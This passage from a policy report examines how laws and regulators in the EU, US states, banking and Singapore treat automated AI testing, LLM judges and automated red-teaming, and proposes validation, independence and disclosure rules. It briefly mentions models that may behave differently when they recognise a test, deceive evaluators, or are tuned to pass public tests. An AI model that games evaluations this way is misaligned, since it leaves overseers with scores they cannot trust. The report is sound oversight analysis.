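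"Standardised protocols" are harder to provide. A company's own judge prompt isn't standardised just because the company always uses it. Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) pointed out that the EU had made these evaluations compulsory although no quality standards for them existed. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) later collected useful practices from fields such as psychology and economics, but only as suggestions. The state of the art also changes. Since Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks on published defences, a developer who tests only with a fixed prompt library would struggle to call the method state of the art.

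Article 53 and Annex XI also require the developer to document its evaluation strategies and results, including the criteria, the metrics and the method for identifying limitations. Where applicable, the developer must describe its arrangements for internal or external adversarial testing. The Act doesn't mention a judge's sensitivity or specificity, but a developer who reports a judge's scores without its error rates has left out one of the main limitations of the evidence.

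The Act lets developers do this testing themselves. *Recital 114*, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, refers to "internal or independent external testing", as appropriate. Under *Article 55(2)*, a developer who follows a harmonised European standard is presumed to comply with the duties the standard covers. A developer who follows neither such a standard nor an approved code of practice must show the European Commission that it has another adequate method of complying.

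### What the Code of Practice would demand of an automated result

The Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice in July 2025, and most of the detail about testing is in its safety chapter. Under Measure 1.2, in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, developers run "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as automated evaluations, throughout a model's life. These don't have to meet the quality requirements in Appendix 3, but the developer must complete a full risk assessment before releasing the model.

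Under the better reading of Measure 1.2, an automated test can count towards the full assessment if it meets Appendix 3. The measure mentions automated evaluations only as an example of a lighter check. It exempts lighter checks from the appendix but doesn't bar automated tests that meet the appendix's requirements. The measure could also be read to mean that automated evaluations are too weak for the full assessment, and the Commission doesn't appear to have ruled on the point.

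Appendix 3 requires internal validity, external validity, reproducibility, strong efforts to draw out what the model can do and, in most cases, outside evaluators. The table applies each requirement to a result from an LLM judge or an automated attack. The Code sets no error rate for judges, so the right-hand column is an interpretation based on the evidence about these methods.

| Requirement | What an automated result would have to show |
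|---|---|
| Internal validity: the result is accurate for the test itself | The judge's errors on human-labelled outputs from this model, enough independent cases, and proof that the judge received the complete record |
| External validity: the result is a guide to behaviour outside the test | Inputs that resemble likely use and misuse, and some evidence that the model didn't behave differently because it recognised the test |
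| Reproducibility: another team can get consistent results | Saved outputs, prompts, settings and model versions, and a judge that others can still run |
| Elicitation: the test draws out the model's real abilities | An attacker model with tools, time and access comparable to those of a capable misuser |
| External evaluation: qualified outsiders assess the model | Outsiders with enough access to test the model and check the developer's grading |

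These requirements can conflict. An adaptive attacker model may find more realistic failures than a fixed set of prompts, but it writes different messages each time. Saving every conversation solves part of the problem, because a second team can regrade the same outputs even if it can't repeat the search exactly.

The elicitation requirement is particularly demanding for automated red-teaming. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), developers must use methods that reduce the risk of underestimating the model or being deceived by it, and must match the abilities of potential misusers. Suitable steps include giving the model more computing time, better tools or extra training. A low success rate from a weak attacker with five attempts per goal would therefore be poor evidence of safety if a real criminal could make thousands of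 attempts. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, included open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour in a template based on the Code. Auditing agents such as Petri could contribute to this testing.

One of the Code's recitals does accept a less advanced method if it can conclusively rule out a systemic risk. If a small model fails even basic questions about laboratory work, a simple automated test might be enough to exclude one route to biological misuse, and it could be graded with an answer key. The developer would still need to show that the model failed because it lacked the knowledge, and not because it refused or misread the format.

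The Code goes furthest beyond the Act on outside evaluation. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), signatories need qualified, independent evaluators unless the model is already proven comparably safe or they can't secure any after reasonable efforts. The evaluators should have adequate access, which can include the model's internal activations and versions with the fewest safeguards. A developer wouldn't meet this requirement by running another company's judge model inside its own test. An outside team could use an LLM judge as one of its tools, but the team itself would have to be qualified and independent.

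### How the Commission can check the evidence

The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists requests for information, access to models and recalls among these powers. The Act also allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

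In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through a law called the Digital Omnibus. ComplexDiscovery, a legal technology publication, reported that the amendments kept the August enforcement date. *EU AI Act Update* (2026), by the law firm Orrick, notes that the amendments expanded the role of the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body. The Commission doesn't appear to have published any decision on whether a developer's automated tests satisfied Article 55.

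For automated results, the Commission's power to demand information and access may matter more than its power to fine, because experts working for it could check whether a system is less safe than its score suggests. They could label a random sample of the developer's saved outputs by hand and measure how often the judge was wrong. They could also run a stronger attack with a larger budget.

How often this happens will depend on how many staff the AI Office has. When the Code came out, the chairs and vice-chairs who led drafting of its safety chapter assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would have systemic-risk duties. They warned hundreds of models might exceed the computing threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to expand the office's safety unit to 100 people. If the number of models grows faster than the staff, the office will have to rely more on what developers choose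 to write about their own judges.

### High-risk systems

An application can be high-risk under the Act whatever model it runs on. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including evaluating people's eligibility for essential benefits for a public authority. A chatbot that explains the rule on adult sons to the woman with the housing question probably falls outside this category, but one that examines her son's payslips and decides whether she still qualifies probably falls within it. A chatbot that replies "from what you've told me, you should still qualify" is harder to classify.

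Article 9 requires developers of high-risk systems to test them before they go on the market or into service. The tests must use metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that the developer defined beforehand and that suit the system's purpose. The Act doesn't set a numerical threshold or specify whether thresholds apply to the judge's raw verdicts or to the true failure rate, which matters because a system can pass by one measure and fail by the other.

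In the earlier example with a limit of 5% bad replies, the benefits chatbot fails on the judge's raw verdicts, passes on the corrected estimate, and fails again if the contractor must show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below the limit. A contractor who picks among these methods after seeing the data hasn't really set the limit in advance, so the test plan needs to specify the method as well as the limit.

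Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. The developer must declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. From the same data, a contractor could declare 92% of replies acceptable using the judge's raw verdicts or 96% after correction, and a buyer couldn't interpret either figure without knowing how the judge was validated. The system must also resist outsiders who try to exploit its weaknesses, for example with inputs designed to cause errors. Automated attacks are an obvious way to look for such weaknesses, but finding none doesn't prove that the system is robust.

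Annex IV requires test logs and test reports that the people responsible have dated and signed. An LLM judge can grade every reply, but a person must still take responsibility for the report. Article 14 separately requires human oversight while the system is in use. Having a caseworker review the chatbot's advice to claimants does not meet the signature requirement or remove the need to check the judge.

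For most uses in Annex III, including benefits, the developer assesses its own compliance. The same company can therefore write the rubric, choose the judge, set the threshold and declare that the system passed. Developers of biometric systems, however, need an outside assessor, called a notified body, unless they apply the relevant harmonised standards or common specifications, in which case they can choose to assess themselves. AI in products such as medical devices follows the assessment procedure for that product, which often involves an outside body.

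These duties don't apply yet. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the Spanish law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the amended dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Some changes took effect on 2 December 2026, but *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, by Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, lists new prohibitions and transparency duties for synthetic content under that date, but no testing duties.

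### State laws in the United States

California's main law on advanced models, SB 53, relies on disclosure. Since January 2026, it has applied to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with more duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks and use outside assessors. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments, the results and how far outside assessors were involved.

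SB 53 doesn't require red-teaming or an outside assessor. A company could comply by disclosing that its own LLM judge graded everything and that no outsider took part. But the law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. If a company published an attack success rate of zero while knowing that its judge misses half of all successful attacks, the state's attorney general could argue that the figure is misleading even though the company calculated it correctly.

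California's employment rules give more direct weight to the quality of a test. Under regulations in force since October 2025, evidence of anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, is relevant to discrimination claims involving automated systems. The quality, effectiveness, recency and scope of the testing are also relevant, as are its results and the employer's response to them. An employer who relied on an unvalidated LLM judge could present the test as evidence, but the claimant could challenge its quality.

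Like SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents. New York City already has a stricter rule for hiring. Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated tool to screen job candidates unless an independent auditor has audited it for bias within the past year. The auditor compares how often the tool selects or favours people of different sexes and ethnic groups. Ordinary code can do the arithmetic, but an LLM judge can't be the auditor, because the city's rules define an auditor as a person or group capable of impartial judgement.

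Colorado no longer gives legal credit for adversarial testing. Its 2024 AI Act would have let a company defend itself by showing that it had found and fixed a violation through red-teaming or certain other methods, and that it otherwise followed a recognised risk framework. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026, before the 2024 Act took effect, so companies never got to use this defence, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026).

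Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* reports that the new law removes the affirmative defences, the duty of reasonable care, the annual impact assessments and the compulsory risk-management programme. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) explains that the original Act also required developers to give deployers documentation about testing. In *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), the privacy group EPIC criticised the loss of many safety and testing requirements. Losing the defences matters less now that the duty of care is gone too, but companies also have less legal reason to test.

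The replacement focuses on transparency, documentation and consumer rights when automated tools "materially influence" important decisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* says the attorney general must issue rules clarifying "materially influence" by that date. Enforcement may start later because the AI company xAI sued over the original Act. LawFuel, a legal news site, reports that a court stay on enforcement also covers the new Act until 14 days after the judge rules on xAI's request for an injunction.

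Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, lets a company defend itself by showing that it discovered a violation through testing, including red-teaming. The Act doesn't require a person to run the test. This kind of defence suits automated red-teaming because the company benefits only when the test finds a failure.

Federal action could still limit state laws. Taft reports that a December 2025 executive order sought to restrict them and named Colorado's, and that the federal government joined xAI's lawsuit. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, but according to LawFuel, it is unclear whether SB 26-189 would survive a challenge based on federal law.

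### When a bank's judge is itself a model

Banks had rules for checking their models long before chatbots existed. Suppose a bank uses a statistical model to score loan applications and an LLM judge to review that model's documentation and test results. If the judge approves a faulty scoring model, the bank may lend to people who can't repay. Does the bank have to validate the judge too?

US guidance covers the scoring model but not the LLM that reviews it. In April 2026, the federal banking agencies replaced their 2011 guidance with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). It applies to complex quantitative methods that use statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates, which includes the scoring model. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", but the bank's own governance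 should still determine suitable controls for the LLM.

The guidance also affects how much of the review the judge can do. Sound practice includes "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective experts who have the independence, skill and standing in the organisation to get changes made. A judge might flag that nobody tested the scoring model on self-employed applicants, but a person has to press the developers to run that test. The agencies also expect validation to include outcomes analysis, which for the scoring model means comparing its predictions with whether borrowers repaid. The nearest equivalent for the judge would be to compare its verdicts with those of experienced validators and with faults that came to light later.

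The bank could also benefit from voluntarily applying two other principles to the judge. The guidance warns about aggregate risk when several models rely on the same data, assumptions or methods, which is a concern when a judge and its target share a base model. The guidance also expects banks to validate products they buy, even when the vendor keeps the code or data secret. A bank that rents a judge through an API can't inspect how the judge was trained, but it can measure the judge's errors on its own documents.

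The guidance isn't binding. Failing to follow it won't lead to supervisory criticism, but regulators can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the national bank regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, also said the agencies planned to ask for information on banks' use of generative and agentic AI.

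The OCC partly filled this gap on 4 November with a framework for its examiners, announced in the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026). Following an executive order, the agency now uses "super intelligence" to mean what it used to call artificial intelligence. In the framework, the OCC (2026) suggests classifying systems by the consequences of failure, the authority they have and the degree of human oversight. A simple program that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. By the same reasoning, a judge needs more independent validation if its approval automatically puts a scoring model into use than if it only writes notes for a human reviewer.

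Morrison Foerster stresses in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) that this framework creates no enforceable requirements either. The law firm also notes that monitoring may cover rare events that could cause serious harm as well as average performance. The judge's average agreement rate would not be enough for such monitoring. Most US banks also answer to state supervisors. Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that the state supervisors' umbrella group published questions, documents and risk tiers for AI examinations in September.

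In Britain, the judge is more likely to count as a model. The Prudential Regulation Authority's supervisory statement SS1/23, in effect since May 2024, defines models to include those with qualitative inputs and outputs, and a written verdict on a loan model could count as a qualitative output. Unlike the US guidance, the statement doesn't exclude generative AI. The regulator expects independent validation in proportion to a model's risk. The statement applies to banks with permission to use internal models to calculate their capital requirements, and it doesn't mention LLM judges by name.

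Singapore takes the broadest approach of the three countries. The Monetary Authority of Singapore issued guidelines on 7 October 2026 that cover all financial institutions and all forms of AI, including generative AI and agents. They take effect a year later, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. An LLM judge is covered whether or not the bank calls it a model. Institutions also remain accountable for third-party AI used in the services they deliver, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026), so a bank remains responsible for a judge supplied by a vendor.

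MAS's proposed guidelines called for testing, human oversight and monitoring in proportion to risk, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS consults on proposed Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. An earlier MAS review described banks that used independent validation or peer review before deployment, depending on the risk, according to the same firm's *MAS publishes information paper on AI model risk management*. Validating an LLM judge wouldn't require another LLM judge, and each one added would also need validating, so at some point people have to grade a sample themselves.

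### Where the law leaves room for automation

Rules either name automated testing, leave the testing method open, or require a person to do part of the work.

| Position | Where it appears | What it means for an automated result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated testing is named | Measure 1.2 of the EU Code of Practice | It can serve as a lighter check between full assessments |
| The method is left open | Articles 9, 15 and 55 of the EU AI Act, California's SB 53, the Texas defence | It can be evidence, and the company has to defend its quality |
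| A person is required | Signed test reports in the EU, New York City's auditor, and "effective challenge" in the non-binding US bank guidance | Software can do much of the work, but named or qualified people remain responsible |

Most of the important duties don't specify a method, so the first serious disputes will probably be about the quality of the testing. No regulator or court appears to have decided whether a company must measure its LLM judge's errors before relying on its scores. Article 55's reference to the "state of the art" supports a strong argument that it must, since methods for measuring and correcting these errors are public and fairly cheap. The counterargument is that the Act doesn't mention this step and experts still disagree about which correction works best.

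What counts as an independent assessment is also unsettled. An outside assessor might rerun the developer's judge, with the developer's rubric, on outputs the developer selected, and would still rely on most of the developer's choices. The EU Code requires independent evaluators with adequate access, and New York City excludes auditors with a financial interest in the tool or its vendor. Neither rule specifically addresses an assessor who uses the developer's judge.

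Records from automated testing could also be used against the company that made them. Suppose the benefits chatbot's judge flags 160 replies, nobody reads them, and a claimant later loses her home because of one of the flagged errors. The contractor might present the test as proof of care, but the claimant's lawyer could use the same log to argue that the contractor ignored a warning. Courts have yet to settle how much an unread flag counts as knowledge, but a company that generates thousands of flags has good reason to decide in advance who will read them.

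## Policy choices on validation, independence, disclosure and accreditation

Existing laws mostly let companies choose how to test and who grades the results, so governments and buyers still have to decide how much weight to give automated results. Because most current proposals address AI assessment in general and don't mention LLM judges, applying them to automated grading takes some inference.

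### When an automated result is enough

A testing duty could allow a judge's score to stand on its own, or it could allow the judge only to pick which outputs people read. Accepting the score saves a lot of reading. At the RAND graders' pace, a person would need 17 hours to read the 160 replies from the benefits chatbot that the judge flagged, and more than 200 hours to read all 2,000.

The case against having people read only the flagged replies is that they never see the harm the judge misses. If the judge's sensitivity is 0.80 and the true failure rate is 4%, 16 of the 1,840 replies it passes are bad. Reading a random 200 of the passed replies takes another 21 hours and finds about two of the 16. That gives a rough idea of how much the judge misses, but leaves most of the missed replies unread.

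The National Fair Housing Alliance and its co-signatories asked NIST to recommend human review, red-teaming and field testing alongside automated benchmarks in high-stakes areas. The main counterargument is cost. Desai (2026), who heads Schellman, a firm that sells AI assurance, warns in *Schellman CEO* that there will be gaps across the market if smaller developers can't afford assurance.

A rule that varies with the stakes would ease this conflict, and the idea has wide support. NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, noted in *Facilitate Internal and Independent Evaluations* (2024) that the riskiest systems may need independent evaluation. The civil-rights groups want a stricter tier for areas such as housing, lending and healthcare, with results broken down by protected group and compulsory monitoring after launch. In *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, Fathom would make outside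 verification compulsory only for catastrophic risks, such as cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over AI, and prefers a voluntary system with incentives for other harms to people and property.

These proposals treat the benefits chatbot differently. The civil-rights letter mentions benefits agencies among the public bodies already using AI, and its list of high-stakes areas is open-ended, so the chatbot would probably fall in the stricter tier. Under Fathom's approach, verification would be voluntary, even though a wrong answer could lead to a family losing its home. The proposals differ on whether "high stakes" refers to the size of the worst disaster or to the effect of one mistake on one person. The second meaning is more appropriate for a public service, because people can't switch to another provider.

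The agency could set its own minimum according to what the chatbot does. The tiers below are an inference from these general proposals.

| What the chatbot does | A possible minimum |
|---|---|
| Gives office addresses and opening hours | An automated check against the agency's records |
| Explains the rules on benefits | A judge grades every test reply, and people read all the flags and a random sample of the passes |
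| Assesses whether a claimant qualifies | People label enough random cases to estimate the failure rate directly, and the judge looks for further failures |

A contractor could try to avoid the strictest tier by calling the chatbot an information service. The agency should therefore read a sample of real conversations and look for replies such as "you should still qualify".

### Who validates the judge

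The simplest option is to require testers to publish the judge's sensitivity and specificity on replies from the system under test. This adds little work because a careful tester already needs the labelled replies used to calculate these figures. For judges that apply regulatory principles, Sarkar would add how often manipulated text flips the verdict and how well the judge's stated confidence matches its accuracy.

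The weakness of this option is that the company picks the sample and evaluates its own work. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* makes the same criticism of internal red-teaming. Companies advertise the results but don't release reproducible evaluations, so governments and independent researchers can't confirm these results.

A regulator could instead keep a secret set of labelled replies and run every judge on it. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft by two members of the US House of Representatives, would have a federal centre catalogue evaluation methods and test how well they work. A secret test set would be one way to test them. In the Senate, the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* also aims to establish standards, metrics and evaluation tools.

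Such a set needn't be large. Besides the 450 or so good replies needed to estimate specificity, about 250 bad ones would measure a sensitivity of 0.80 to within five percentage points. One person could label all 700 in about two weeks. But judges make different errors on different targets, as Fiedler found, so a good score on other chatbots' replies may not carry over to the chatbot being assessed. Repeated attempts would also make scores on the secret set less reliable. If a company submitted 20 judge prompts, each with a true sensitivity of 0.80 and independent errors, the best would score about 85% by luck, so the regulator would have to limit the number of attempts.

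The remaining option is an officially approved judge that every tester uses, so that buyers could compare results more easily. However, the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology considered certifying assurance processes in its 2025 roadmap and decided that the market wasn't ready. It wasn't discussing LLM judges, but its objections apply to them. Certification under one cybersecurity scheme took six months to a year on average, and certificates can't keep up with changing practice and may suggest that experts agree when they don't. An approved judge would need a new certificate every time its prompt was reworded. If everyone used the same judge, every developer could also learn to exploit the same blind spots.

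Published error rates are the best starting point because they apply to the actual system. To deal with the conflict of interest, a regulator could draw its own random sample from the tester's saved outputs and have people label it without seeing the judge's verdicts. This would expose a validation sample chosen to make the judge look accurate, without requiring the regulator to keep anything permanently secret.

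### Separating the judge, the assessor and the money

A regulator could ban testers from using a judge made by the target's developer, because related models may share blind spots or favour each other's writing, and the developer gains from a good score. But a judge from another developer may make the same mistakes, since many models learn from similar data, and the most accurate judge for a less common language may come from the target's own family. Research hasn't yet measured judges' preference for related models well enough to justify a general ban. Testers who use a related judge should disclose the relationship and measure the judge's errors on that target.

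In *AI Act*, researchers at ZEW, an economics institute in Mannheim, propose splitting red-teaming between four independent parties: the organisers, the attackers, the developer, and validators who decide whether a reply counts as a failure. In automated red-teaming, an LLM judge often does the validators' job while also guiding the attack. Under ZEW's principle, someone else would have to confirm the results.

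ZEW also wants the developer to pay, and to pay less when the attackers find fewer failures, which would give it a reason to fix problems before the test. But the developer would also pay for the judge's mistakes. In the earlier example of 10,000 attack attempts, the judge flagged 288 successes, of which 90 were real. At €100 per finding, the developer would owe €28,800 for €9,000 worth of failures, and the attackers would have no reason to point out the error. They could also repeat one trick hundreds of times. The scheme would work better if people confirmed each finding and the developer paid once per distinct fault.

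Paying an assessor creates a conflict of interest even when nobody cheats. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* notes that many assessors are small and can easily become dependent on the companies they evaluate. The White House accord of September 2026 doesn't solve this. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December. The pledges are voluntary, and there is no deadline for finishing the audits. Desai objects that the accord doesn't define who is qualified or what independence means, so a firm could audit safeguards it helped design. Schellman would benefit from stricter qualifications, but Desai is right that the accord leaves both terms undefined.

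The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* proposes a federal body that would accredit auditors and assign them to audits. Companies would fund the system through opt-in fees but wouldn't choose their auditor. This addresses the main problem, which is that an auditor who reports bad news can lose the next job to a friendlier rival. The weak point is that a company could decline to join. Political pressure is another risk, and the proposal itself argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent.

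Independent assessors may also have less access to the system. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, points out that self-assessment can be thorough because insiders have direct access (CDT, 2025). Some outside work is closer to self-assessment than to an audit. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, counts specialists who add expertise or staff to a developer's own testing as third-party assessors. Such specialists may find serious faults, but a buyer shouldn't treat their work as independent verification of the developer's claims.

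Better technology could reduce this trade-off. The UK roadmap describes a pilot of secure enclaves by the AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. These protected computing environments let an assessor test a system without exposing confidential material. Checking a judge for errors does not require full access to the model. An assessor can start with the saved replies, the verdicts and the exact judge prompt.

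### What accreditation can vouch for

An accreditation scheme can approve individual assessors, their methods or their firms. The UK roadmap favoured approving individuals, through professional certification or registration. It described a market of more than 524 companies whose quality was unclear, and cited an estimate that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use harmful metrics. Certified staff would give buyers some assurance of competence. But the roadmap acknowledged that the profession's boundaries were undefined and that it might be too early to found a regulated body.

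GOV.UK now labels the roadmap a publication of the 2024 to 2026 Starmer government, but work on it has continued. *One year on* (2026), an event page from the technology trade body techUK, described progress in September. A consortium chaired by BCS, the professional institute for computing, was drafting a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework and a map of the information assessors need, and the National Physical Laboratory had launched a Centre for AI Measurement. But Britain still had no agreed skills framework or professional body for AI assurance. The government had planned to open an £11 million innovation fund in the spring, yet techUK was still discussing what the fund should prioritise "as it opens for applications".

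UKAS, Britain's national accreditation body, has already accredited organisations, including Schellman, to certify companies' AI management systems under ISO/IEC 42001. That certificate covers a company's procedures but not the verdicts of its LLM judge. The think tank interface has called on the EU's AI Office to accredit independent assessors and on governments to help fund the market. The US House draft would license "independent verification organizations" to audit the largest developers. Judging by their general aims, any of these schemes would have to examine whether assessors can validate a judge to be useful for automated tests.

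Governments also disagree about whether audits should be compulsory before such schemes mature. ML Strategies, a consultancy, describes Illinois's S.B. 315, which passed in 2026, as the first state requirement for annual independent audits of frontier models. California's debate is also moving towards mandatory audits, but CalMatters' *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all* (2026) reports that lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls.

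The argument for acting early is that a legal duty creates demand, which gives firms a reason to train assessors, but a vague duty may produce worthless audits, which is a reason to wait. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* cites New York City's hiring law as a warning, because the law's scope seems to have been too narrow to change what employers do. A mandate also can't solve the measurement problem. According to CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), it is still notoriously hard to build evaluations that measure what assessors want them to. A sensible first mandate would therefore cover a few high-stakes uses and require assessors to report the limits of their tests.

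Buyers can set assurance requirements without waiting for a new law. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* says investors and insurers already ask for assurance evidence, and that some procurement teams treat AI governance as a contractual obligation. The benefits agency could put its own validation and disclosure requirements in the contract.

### Public and secret tests

Publishing a test lets outsiders find its mistakes. Chouldechova and colleagues, for example, could spot the harmless requests in a set of attack goals only because they could read it. But developers can also train on the published prompts, or run a public judge on draft replies and keep the wording it scores highest. The National Fair Housing Alliance warns that developers often optimise their models for evaluation frameworks. Some successful attacks are also dangerous to publish while they still work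 on other systems.

The rules of a test are easier to publish than its contents. In September 2026, the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged President Trump to publish the voluntary federal framework for reviewing frontier models. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that the White House would not say whether it would publish the framework. The letter doesn't discuss LLM judges, but the same reasoning supports publishing a judge's rubric, scoring method and error rates, which don't reveal the test questions. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site that gives its authors' own views, calls for evaluations to protect proprietary information while explaining results to the people affected.

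An assessor can also detect tuning by comparing scores on public and secret questions. Suppose caseworkers write 800 questions, and software randomly splits them into a public set and a secret set of 400 each. The chatbot gets 98% right on the public set and 92% on the secret set. The six-point gap has a margin of error of about three points, so it is unlikely to be chance, and the contractor has probably tuned the chatbot to the public questions. The agency should rely on the 92% score. After each round, the assessor can publish the secret questions and replace them with new ones.

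Keeping the judge secret creates a fairness problem. A contractor whose chatbot fails should be able to see the failed replies, the rubric and the reasons for the verdicts, and to ask a person to review the verdicts. The assessor can allow this after the test without giving contractors unlimited use of the judge beforehand.

### When the judge changes

Keeping one fixed version of the judge makes results comparable over time, but the supplier may withdraw that version, as the housing evaluators found. Testers can avoid this by using a saved copy of an open model, though an old judge may become less accurate as chatbots' styles change.

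Retained logs make a replacement judge much easier to check. Suppose the agency has kept 500 replies from the last test. The old judge flags 40 of them and the new one flags 60, with 30 flagged by both. The new judge is stricter by four percentage points, with a margin of error of about 2.5 points, so a higher failure rate in the next test may come from the judge instead of the chatbot. People can find out which judge is more accurate on this set by reading only the 40 replies where the two disagree. Reading those 40 can't reveal errors that both judges make, so the agency also needs some fresh human labels. The agency must protect any real conversations in the logs for as long as it keeps them.

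Revalidation could follow a fixed schedule or be triggered by changes to the system. Desai describes a new offering from the US accountants' body AICPA and the certification company AIUC, which combines an examination of a company's security controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents. A fixed schedule is easy to enforce, but with quarterly tests a contractor could update the chatbot the day after one and leave it unchecked for nearly three months. The agency could instead require a retest whenever the model, judge prompt or benefit rules change, but suppliers sometimes change a model without telling customers, so the agency also needs a regular check. It could rerun a small set of saved cases every week and do a full revalidation when the results shift.

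### Whether passing should bring legal protection

Supporters of legal protection argue that it gives companies a reason to test, because without it they may prefer not to look for faults that a claimant's lawyer could use in court. Fathom includes legal clarity and access to insurance among the incentives for voluntary verification. CDT warns that a badly designed system of third-party assessment could protect AI companies more than people. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports on a House Democrat's draft bill to help people harmed by AI sue its developers.

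Whether protection encourages good testing depends on what a contractor must do to get it. A rule that protects contractors when a test finds no failures rewards them for running small tests and using poor judges. Suppose a chatbot's true failure rate is 4%. With a perfect judge, a test of 30 prompts has a 29% chance of finding no failures, while a test of 300 prompts has a chance of about one in 200,000. If the judge misses four in ten failures, the chance with 30 prompts rises to 48%.

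A better rule would require the contractor to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below a limit. By the rule of three, a limit of 1% would require about 300 random cases with no failures, so a test of 30 prompts could never qualify. Contractors could still repeat the test until they passed. A chatbot exactly at the limit has about a 5% chance of passing each new test, and about a 40% chance of passing at least one out of ten. The rule would therefore also have to require contractors to register every test in advance and report all the results.

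Fathom prefers standards that define what is safe enough over standards that only specify how to measure it. A law that based protection on automated grading would need to specify both the safety threshold and the measurement method, because the benefits chatbot could pass or fail the same 5% limit depending on how the tester corrected the judge's errors.

Texas offers a defence to a company that finds a violation. This is a better incentive than protecting a company that passes a test, provided the company that finds the fault also has to fix it. A lower fine for a fault that the company found and reported encourages it to search, but protection from compensation claims leaves the loss with the claimant, who had no say in how the chatbot was tested. A good test should count as evidence of care in court, and the claimant should be able to challenge it.

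The case for protecting outside researchers is stronger. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for a legal safe harbour for independent AI evaluation, according to Stanford HAI. Security researchers who test ordinary software already have some similar protection. A safe harbour for AI researchers would encourage tests that developers don't control, without letting companies avoid responsibility for harm.

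### When the regulator uses a judge

Regulators could use LLM judges in their own work, for example to sort thousands of financial promotions and send the doubtful ones to staff. This would let them check more promotions, since staff may otherwise read only a small share. The risk is that companies would learn which phrases the judge scores highly, like the reassuring statements in Sarkar's manipulated promotions. Sarkar calls this "compliance theatre", because the wording improves while the product stays the same.

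In the same study, the judge's output was malformed for 7% to 16% of the standard promotions, and the accuracy figures exclude those cases. At those rates, a regulator checking 10,000 promotions would still have to retry 700 to 1,600 of them or send them to a human reader.

A regulator's judge should therefore help decide what staff read first, while people make every decision to approve or penalise. Staff also need to read a random sample of what the judge passed, or nobody will check the companies that have learned to pass it. The regulator should publish its judge's error rates, including the rate on manipulated text, since it would expect the same from companies. These safeguards are partly an inference from Sarkar's recommendations.

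### A test disclosure for the benefits chatbot

Most of these choices depend on information that a buyer can ask for now. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) includes a report template, with space for recommended improvements, as part of a wider assurance framework. A disclosure for an automated test can be much shorter. The example below uses invented results. Its main figure comes from human labels because the judge hardly improves the estimate when failures are this rare.

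| Item | Disclosure |
|---|---|
| Result | About 4% of replies gave bad advice, with a margin of 1.2 percentage points. The agency's limit is 5%, and the test can't rule out a higher rate. The agency has launched the chatbot for general information only, and caseworkers handle questions about individual eligibility. |
| Assessor | The agency chose an outside firm, and the contractor paid. The firm had no part in building the chatbot. |
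| Judge version | The firm used one fixed model version, dated 12 January, from a different developer than the chatbot's model. An annex gives the full prompt and settings. |
| Rubric | Caseworkers wrote it before the test. A reply fails if it states a rule wrongly or omits a duty to report a change in income. The rubric doesn't cover tone. |
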